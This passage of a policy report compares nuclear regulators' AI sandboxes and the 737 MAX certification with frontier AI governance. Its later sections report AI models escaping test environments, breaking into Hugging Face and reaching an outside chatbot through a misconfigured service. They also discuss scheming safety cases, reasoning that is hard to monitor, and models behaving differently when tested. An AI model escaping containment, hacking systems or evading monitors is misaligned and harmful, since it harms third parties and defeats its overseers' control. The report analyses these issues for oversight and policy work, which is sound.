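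The discussion of plant data was mostly about how much authority to give the AI. It could report to a panel of engineers, make decisions that people could review, or monitor the plant continuously and decide by itself. ONR and the Environment Agency report that, in the separate workshop, ONR said it would be difficult to use machine learning as the main argument for structures with the highest safety significance. For less important structures, it might support the safety case more directly. ONR could give this fairly plain answer without prejudging anything because nobody had applied.

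Besides recommending a stronger glovebox, participants advised licensees to assume that the AI has failed wherever a failure would have serious consequences. Suppose the pond robot meets an obstacle 50 times a year. If it is assumed to drive at every obstacle, its guard can fail no more than once in 500 demands to keep collisions to one in ten years. This assumption is pessimistic if the classifier is good, but it gives engineers a design target without requiring an estimate of the AI's reliability.

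Some of the advice was discouraging. Participants thought that systems that keep learning in use were unlikely to be justifiable for any safety function, and might not fit ONR's guidance on the two licence conditions covering plant modifications and operating instructions. A licensee that moves an AI system to a new job should also assume that the old training data is inadequate unless it can show otherwise.

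The deep-dive topics for the two applications were very different, which the regulators took as a sign that principles would suit AI better than detailed rules. Two examples are limited evidence for this, and ONR already regulated by principles.

Before starting their sandbox, ONR and the Environment Agency asked the Civil Aviation Authority about its own, which had been running for three years. The Civil Aviation Authority told them to expect many applications to fail, but said everyone would learn about the problems quickly. A high failure rate can be a good result. For example, suppose ten proposals would each cost £1 million to take to a formal decision, and six would fail there. If a sandbox costing £100,000 per proposal catches four of the six early, the industry and its regulator spend £1 million to save £4 million.

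### Weld X-rays and nuclear waste

ONR's next sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026, with £261,028 from the government's Regulatory Innovation Office (ONR, 2025). The Environment Agency, HSE and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator took part, and four dutyholders supplied the examples. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C wanted to use AI to read X-rays of welds. Sellafield Ltd and Nuclear Restoration Services, which is decommissioning old reactors, wanted to use it for radioactive waste.

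| Task | What the AI would do | Who or what would check it | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld X-rays | Find defects, then decide which are serious | A radiographer reviews images with serious defects and a sample of those the AI has cleared | Detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence |
| Waste sludge | Judge from video of falling drops how runny the sludge is | The operator decides how far to fill the storage skip | Get at least two drops in every three right |
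| Sorting waste | Pick out particular items | A gamma detector checks the items it picks out | No waste in the wrong category |

ONR cites estimates of possible savings of about £20 million for a typical new power station from the weld system and £100 million to £500 million from the sludge system.

The discussions used three claims from Adelard's 2023 outline: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will meet them in the future. For the weld X-rays, defining the requirements means deciding which flaws count as serious and how many false alarms are tolerable.

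The second claim already had a criterion, the industry's current standard of 90% detection with 95% confidence. Software could meet it by detecting 29 defects out of 29, as calculated earlier, or 45 out of 46. But defects are rare in nuclear welds. If one weld in 100 has a serious defect, the developer needs about 2,900 X-rays to collect 29 test examples, and more to train the software. Participants discussed using images from other industries or artificial ones, but ONR left each project to decide whether these were suitable.

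The claim about the future is the least familiar to a welding engineer. A new X-ray machine could change the images enough to cause the software to make errors, and radiographers who no longer look at most of the films may lose the skill they need to check the software. ONR said that not every change would require the licensee to validate the whole system again. The licensee would need a method for deciding which changes required it.

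### What the participants found out

Several regulators had checked whether existing regulation would rule out the ideas, and ONR reported that they had found nothing fundamental. The licensees could not have learned this from ONR's published principles, which were not written with AI in mind.

They also learned that ONR was open to bolder ideas than the ones they had brought. The participants discussed giving the AI more safety-related roles, partly to find out which would attract a regulator's attention. Such feedback is useful to a licensee that has cut back its plans because it expects resistance, as some at the 2019 robotics workshop had. ONR's innovation lead, Paolo Picca, says in an interview (Hall, *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation*) that regulators are often more open to new ideas than companies expect, and that a regulator with objections should explain them.

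Extra protection during early operation can also be temporary. A licensee could relax some controls as it learned how often the AI made mistakes, provided the system failed safely. A company planning a waste-sorting plant can allow for this from the start, for example by leaving room for manual inspection that it may later remove.

The licensees still did not know whether ONR would accept any of the systems. Because the findings are not a formal position, a licensee cannot cite the report to an inspector as proof that ONR has already agreed. The sandbox also left much of the evidence unsettled. The weld software's developers had trained and tested it only on images with defects, so their tests could not measure how often it would flag a sound weld. The waste-sorting software detected about 80% of its targets, while the existing manual process puts nothing in the wrong category. ONR expected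 that, for now, an evidence framework would probably have to be defined for each application.

The sandbox therefore did more to settle whether AI was allowed than how much proof was needed. The partners said it had reduced their uncertainty, but ONR does not say by how much. ONR plans to review progress with them in early 2027. If one of them has submitted a real safety case by then, ONR could compare its assessment of that case with the advice it gave in the sandbox.

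In its funding proposal, ONR had suggested something more definite, a scale of "regulatory readiness" that would rate an AI system for a particular use. Possible criteria included whether the licensee understood how the AI could fail, had independent guards, could draw on operating experience and had made clear what people and the AI were each responsible for. The final report does not contain such a scale, though ONR planned to explore wider frameworks by the end of 2026. A published scale would help licensees that had not taken part.

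### An international sandbox

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, is running a similar exercise called RegLab. The NEA's *International RegLab Project* describes four rounds between March 2025 and August 2027, with regulators or their technical advisers from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States. RegLab uses hypothetical examples. The agency says the project is not a shortcut through regulation or an endorsement of a technology.

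About 30 people met in Toronto in October 2025 for the main workshop of the first round. According to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, they considered an AI system that monitors data from many sensors for signs that a plant is behaving abnormally. The system might detect faults early, but the operator might also use it to justify running the plant closer to its safety limits.

The report on this round came out in 2026. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants wanted AI systems to give reasons an auditor could check, but found that this would not be enough where a failure could have serious safety consequences. An AI can explain clearly which readings led it to a conclusion and still be wrong. The plant would need other layers of protection, and the AI's training data would have to be representative and well managed.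 Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that one option was to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model of the plant.

This agrees with the British sandboxes, but the support isn't fully independent because ONR took part in all of them. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) traces RegLab to the 2023 pilot. The report also recommended working groups to write guidance on testing AI and on the limits of its use, so experts from seven countries had not agreed on an evidence criterion either.

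Nuclear News reports a concern that legal responsibility might shift if regulators could see a plant's live data, because an operator that missed a fault could point out that the regulator had been watching the same readings. Early advice can make responsibility unclear in much the same way, since a licensee whose robot causes an accident may say that ONR knew about the design and raised no objection.

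The second round covered AI agents that plan maintenance, either under human supervision or fully autonomously. About 40 people from eight countries met in South Korea in May 2026 to discuss them, and NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) says a public report will follow.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can also work so closely with a company that it stops checking properly. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check parts of a design. The manufacturer pays them, but they are supposed to act for the FAA. This makes sense up to a point, because the FAA could not employ enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft.

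Boeing employees did this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight control software, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. A fault in a single sensor could trigger it. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames Boeing for faulty technical assumptions and a lack of openness. It also describes "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA and attributes this to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA sometimes overruled its own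 technical experts.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who is independent of the committee, found similar weaknesses. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* reports that the FAA and Boeing followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The delegation system did not ensure that the Boeing employees were independent enough, and FAA engineers struggled to combine certification work with oversight.

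The FAA had worked with Boeing for years but still lacked the information it needed. The House report, as quoted by Good Morning America, found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety and had played down how new it was to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. Even with frequent meetings, a regulator that relies on a company to identify what matters can miss the most dangerous part of a design.

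The problem continued after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator trials of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails, during the tests to return the aircraft to service. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the certification system was broken but accepted that it could improve.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose critical information about systems like MCAS, and it requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf at makers of large airliners. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates the approval of a critical design feature.

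Two months later, the inspector general reported that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations, but the inspector general's website still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on new technology in existing aircraft models, which applies directly to a case like MCAS. A later audit found weaknesses in how the FAA oversees Boeing's factories (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*).

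ONR's sandboxes are much less risky than this. ONR does not let a licensee's staff make regulatory findings, and the participants discussed outlines of safety cases that nobody had submitted. But ONR also depends on companies to describe their systems, and it has few AI specialists to divide between advising companies and judging their safety cases.

### Keeping advice separate from the decision

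ONR's main safeguard is to have a separate team assess any real application. This protects people who live near the site, because the assessors have no earlier opinion to defend. It also makes the advice less useful to the licensee, because the second team may disagree with the first. ONR is sharing what it learned with its other inspectors, which should make the advice a better guide to the decision. But assessors add little protection if they adopt their colleagues' conclusions without checking them, as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

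Written records can help with both problems, especially if they state what the advice depends on. ONR might tell the weld developers that their approach looks reasonable as long as a radiographer reviews one in ten of the cleared images. If the licensee later cuts this to one in 100, ONR can change its view without contradicting its earlier advice. If nothing has changed, an assessor who disagrees should have to explain why, much as the FAA does when it reopens an agreed means of compliance. But the FAA still has work to do on its own record-keeping. The inspector general's other open recommendation is for formal documentation of approvals and flight tests by the FAA group that evaluates pilot training.

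ONR published its findings from both sandboxes, so competitors could read much of the advice and outsiders could criticise it. After the second report came out, someone made a freedom of information request to find out whom ONR had consulted and what they had discussed. In July 2026, ONR released the launch slides, an attendee list and the funding proposal, but withheld personal details and some technical, financial and commercial information (ONR, 2026). Keeping a contractor's prices secret is reasonable, but without the technical details an outsider may not be able to tell whether the regulator's advice was sound.

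Participation was also only partly open. ONR advertised on LinkedIn and invited everyone who expressed an interest to the launch, which more than 70 people attended. But according to ONR's slides from the event, *RIO funding launch meeting*, the industry leads for each use would drive the selection of participants. Companies had to pay their own costs, and ONR accepts that the short timetable limited suppliers' chance to join. The partners it names include regulators, licensees, a testing company and a university, but no trade union or residents' group.

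Future funding could make this worse. Government grants come through competitions whose timing may not suit the industry, so ONR is considering asking the industry to pay. If the companies whose ideas are under discussion paid for the sandbox and chose the topics, ONR would have an incentive to please them. A charge on all licensees, with ONR choosing the topics, would weaken that incentive.

How many ideas fail also matters. The Civil Aviation Authority saw many failures in its sandbox, while ONR found no fundamental obstacle to any of the examples in its second sandbox. The licensees may simply have chosen well, since ONR gave priority to ideas they had already explored and the AI often had a minor role. But the project's stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI, and ONR was reporting on its own success. Its encouragement would be easier to trust if it also published the ideas it had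 advised companies to drop, with the reasons.

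## What frontier AI developers must show, and who judges it

The companies in ONR's sandbox did not know what proof would satisfy ONR, but they knew that ONR would judge their safety cases. Frontier AI developers usually have no such judge. As of December 2026, they can train a more capable model, give it to their staff and release it to the public without permission from a regulator in California, Britain or the European Union. Some of these places impose legal duties, but mostly leave developers to decide how much risk is tolerable and how to prove that a model stays within that limit.

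### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. At 400 trillion calculations per second each, 30,000 chips would need about three months to perform 10^26 calculations.

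California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but no official has to approve the framework, and the law gives nobody the power to block a release.

In SB 53, the legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, but set no limit on how likely such an incident may be. ONR treats accidents that kill 100 people or more as unacceptable if they are more likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Under SB 53, a developer could tolerate a risk a hundred times greater, provided it described its approach and followed it.

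*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Because companies hold much of the expertise, lawmakers trust them to design their own precautions and disclose the supporting evidence, while government bodies check their claims. ONR makes much the same argument for letting licensees choose their own methods. But ONR can refuse to let a plant operate, so licensees have a stronger reason to make their evidence convincing than AI developers do.

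In SB 53's first year, AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into other organisations' databases, so there is plenty of evidence that the risks are real. It is harder to say whether the law made anyone safer. Ziosi and colleagues list basic choices that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. They also want the government to receive more information about serious incidents, and the state to prepare for AI that can do AI research by itself. After working on the report, one of the writers moved to Anthropic and another to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

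Enforcing a company's own promises can also discourage it from making them. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test every model but skips one. Another promises outside tests "where appropriate" and decides that no model needs them. Only the first has broken its framework, although it did far more testing. This matters beyond California, because SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

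### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Providers must assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice details how, and a provider that signs it is presumed to comply with the Act.

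The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. These can include restricting a model's sale or withdrawing it from the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than $1 million per violation.

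The Commission therefore can't refuse permission beforehand. It can withdraw permission, but it has not said what level of risk would lead it to do so. Under the code, providers sort risks into tiers, choose their own criteria for accepting them and justify the choice. Martino Lena objects that providers also have a good deal of freedom to decide what counts as an adequate justification.

One of her examples is how OpenAI scored refusals when it tested a model called GPT-6 Astra. Developers test whether a model could help with dangerous tasks, but a model trained to refuse such requests may decline to try. Suppose it completes 40 tasks out of 100, fails at 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 40% if the tester counts refusals as failures, 57% if the tester leaves them out, and 70% if the tester counts them as successes. If the company's threshold for stronger safeguards were 50%, this choice would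 decide whether the model needed them. OpenAI made the cautious choice, counting refusals as successes, and disclosed it. But nobody required it to present this as a judgement that it would rather overestimate the model's abilities than underestimate them.

She also points out that OpenAI released Astra even though it found the model's reasoning harder to monitor than before. OpenAI relied mainly on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as the developers intended, and committed to accepting no further loss in its ability to monitor the reasoning. Better measurements could show how much of that ability OpenAI had lost, but not how much loss is acceptable.

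Martino Lena thinks that expecting fixed safety standards is too optimistic while the technology changes so fast. She proposes that the Commission's AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make safety judgements, so that each company has to explain its decisions under the same headings. This would somewhat resemble SORA, the drone assessment method, if SORA listed its safety objectives without specifying the level of proof required. Officials could at least see which company's decisions differed from the others', but developers would still not know how much proof was enough.

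### Britain's voluntary best practice

The AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how it briefly lost that access. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic also released one model, Mythos 5.1, without letting the institute examine it first.

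The AI Security Institute wants to help the industry establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. Its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It is not asking for the power to stop a release, which the MPs' report *Guardrails for growth* found that nobody in Britain has. The institute's paper also warns that AI progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model.

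Good practice on nuclear sites developed in a similar way. But a nuclear licensee has to justify any departure from it, while a frontier developer can ignore the institute's advice without telling the institute why.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in July a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first guidance on best practice for evaluating AI. With shared methods, two institutes testing the same model would be more likely to get the same result. That would help a regulator write an evidence criterion later, but it would not determine which result is good enough.

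### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Most of the criteria now in use come from the companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares the policies of twelve developers. These policies typically name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. They also tend to include conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, and a procedure for changing the policy.

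OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as cyberattacks, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce the risk before it releases the model. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the safeguards are good enough. The leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

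In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. It describes three tiers of capability for each main risk except manipulation, where OpenAI's approach is still exploratory. In the top tier for cyberattacks, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including test scores. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was.

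That last habit is a sensible evidence criterion because it puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. However, the tiers measure what a model can do, not the likelihood of harm. OpenAI uses them to decide when it needs better safeguards, but they set no numerical limit on the risk that may remain once those safeguards are in place. OpenAI says it records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. An outside reviewer with access to those records would learn a lot from them.

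A company can also change its criteria when a model gets close to them. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as Astra neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It had a good reason, because in July its models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new monitoring used about 20% more computing power, which a company merely looking for an excuse would probably not have accepted. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach Critical and accepted that this called for stronger safeguards. But no outsider had to agree to the new rules, and a less careful company could have used the same freedom to loosen them.

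### OpenAI's safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

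On 18 November, OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* how it handles a model from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three stages. A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or withhold the release.

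| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | OpenAI's own systems, including source code and Slack messages, and the internet | Alignment, software that flags dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| Public release | Wherever individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, flagging software, and investigation after the fact |

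The research stage most resembles the guarded pond robot. OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it surrounds the model with several barriers and uses teams of its strongest models to look for weaknesses in them. It has also built a central switch that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An outsider could check that claim by timing the switch, without knowing what the model is thinking.

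On 20 September a model in training got past the barriers by exploiting a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. A faster off switch would have saved little of that time, because most of the delay came before anyone used the switch. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added further barriers. It now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

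Once staff start using a model for real work, OpenAI has to remove most of its isolation, because the model is useful only if it can reach the company's systems. OpenAI then depends more on tests of the model's alignment and on its own ability to spot bad behaviour. The safety case gets harder to prove just as a failure becomes more serious. To compensate, OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models at this stage and replays records of earlier programming work to see how a new model behaves.

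OpenAI also decides whether its own case is good enough. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. On paper, this is more scrutiny than the Nimrod's safety case received from the people who were supposed to read it. But OpenAI writes the case, sets the standard, employs the reviewers and profits from the release.

### Assessors inside the companies

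Developers have begun to let outsiders watch them work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, and a model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the first reason, since the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

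In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access much like its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators can see this material and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto those conclusions. However, the company kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

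In October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep the information from rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed.

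METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The difficulty comes partly from how a company treats uncertainty. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

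Suppose a company's threshold is 2, and its estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.2. There is about a 44% chance that the true figure is above 2. If the company only compares its best estimate with the threshold, it has not crossed. If it has to rule out a crossing with 95% confidence, it must act once its estimate reaches about 1.67. A company that publishes its threshold without the required confidence level has therefore stated only part of its acceptance criterion.

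OpenAI's arrangements are more restricted. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the company's controls. They will look at training, evaluations and staff use, and may publicly explain the limits of their work.

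Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will have six weeks from early December. Its terms, set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, are unusually clear:

- Its staff may read OpenAI's safety case documentation, selected alignment tests and the unedited reasoning of a handful of models.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
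- OpenAI pays for computing but pays Transluce nothing.
- Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.
- The board's safety committee gets the full version.

The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap. If Transluce found a fault in a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

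Sam Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's terms require its assessors to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee it has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise.

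Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is misleading because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. He adds that METR is short of staff and that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself has disclosed. METR's willingness to question Anthropic's threshold counts against the charge that it is too friendly, but it can't make Anthropic act on its findings.

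The law could give assessors a right of access, so that they would not depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. Even with a legal right of access, an auditor would still need a criterion to audit against.

### Standards set after an accident

If nobody sets an acceptance criterion in advance, a court may set one after an incident. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to decide what safeguards a competent developer would have had in July, when no regulator had specified any.

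The 1949 judgment behind Britain's ALARP duty came about in much the same way, after a miner died. A court ruling on an actual accident has facts that a regulator lacks when writing rules for a hypothetical one.

A court also judges the company in hindsight, and knowing that an escape happened may lead it to overestimate how likely the escape was. Suppose better isolation would have cost $5 million and removed a 2% chance of an escape causing $100 million of harm. The expected benefit was $2 million, so a company weighing costs against benefits might have decided against the isolation. If the court puts the chance at 20%, the expected benefit becomes $20 million and the company looks careless.

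OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* contains facts that either side could use. The agents had no instruction to attack Hugging Face, which suggests that OpenAI did not expect it. But OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards, so a lawyer could argue that it should have expected them to try to get out. The two sides may also settle, and other developers would then learn how much the accident cost but not what standard a court would have applied.

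The Commission may also apply its rules after an incident. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If so, the Act has a gap at the testing stage, where these accidents happened; otherwise, the companies had duties at that stage that they may not have known about.

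| | Who sets the tolerable risk? | Who decides what proof is enough? | Can anyone refuse permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | The developer; the state defines only the size of a catastrophe | The developer; the state can check its claims | No, but the state can seek penalties |
| European Union | The developer, which must justify its choice | The developer at first; the Commission can disagree | Not before release, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
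| Britain | The developer | The developer; the AI Security Institute offers advice | No |
| OpenAI's internal reviews | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from staff and oversight by a board committee | OpenAI itself |
| Embedded assessors | The developer | The developer; assessors can publish a different view, subject to redactions | No |
| Lawsuits | A court, after the harm | A court, after the harm | Not in advance |

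## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI safety cases

Frontier developers mostly set their own acceptance criteria, so they are free to copy the methods that engineers used for robots, but it is less clear that those methods would work. The engineers could keep a robot in one place, put a simple guard around it and compare it with the people who used to do the job. Developers may be unable to do the same for a model that anyone can use for almost anything.

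### How safety cases came to AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds, to suit increasingly powerful AI:

- Inability: the system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: it cannot do so given the measures around it.
- Trustworthiness: it could do great harm but behaves well.
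- Deference: credible AI advisers vouch for its safety.

Later that year, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explained in *Safety cases for frontier AI* why regulators might prefer safety cases to detailed rules. They repeated the familiar arguments that rules go out of date and that developers know their technology best, and added that the few companies involved can afford the work. They also thought safety cases could lead to rules, because once a method had been shown to work on the most advanced models, a regulator could require it for later models of similar capability.

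One paper used an illustrative threshold that treated a model as unacceptably risky if it had at least a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation generally stops asking for improvements when the risk of an accident killing 100 or more people falls below the same annual probability. Nobody can measure such a small probability for an AI model, so the paper expected early safety cases to rely on thresholds for what a model can do.

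Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), safety engineers at the University of York, objected to this starting point in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded). They complained that most work on frontier AI judged a model's capabilities apart from any particular setting. They want one safety case for the whole system, including the people who use it and the ethical trade-offs. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon, for example, does harm only if somebody has the motive and materials to follow the explanation. This argument is less convincing for AI agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed a way out of OpenAI's test, but they did not need a person with bad intentions.

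Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the discipline behind it. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence for that. Many AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and rely on testers having found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues would also want to know what the developer did earlier, for example whether it changed the training to limit what the model learned about weapons. OpenAI's plan to document safety during training partly addresses this complaint.

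*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reviews in detail Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers praised the argument's clear structure but could find no definition of "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe, which is reasonable, but the reviewers could not judge the case without a definition. They therefore had to supply this part of the risk criterion themselves, after DeepMind had finished its argument: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

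They also asked how much DeepMind's tests proved. A test result supports a claim to the extent that the result is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model that lacks a dangerous skill fails a test 95% of the time, while a model that has the skill still fails 40% of the time, perhaps because the testers prompted it badly. A failure is about 2.4 times as likely if the model lacks the skill, so a reviewer who began with 50% confidence that it lacks the skill should move to about 70%. Failures on three independent tests would raise that confidence to about 93%, but failures on three nearly identical tests might leave it close to 70%.

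The reviewers gave no probabilities of their own, because the tests overlapped and any figures would have been highly subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini does badly at the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use.

### A cyber safety case with the gaps marked

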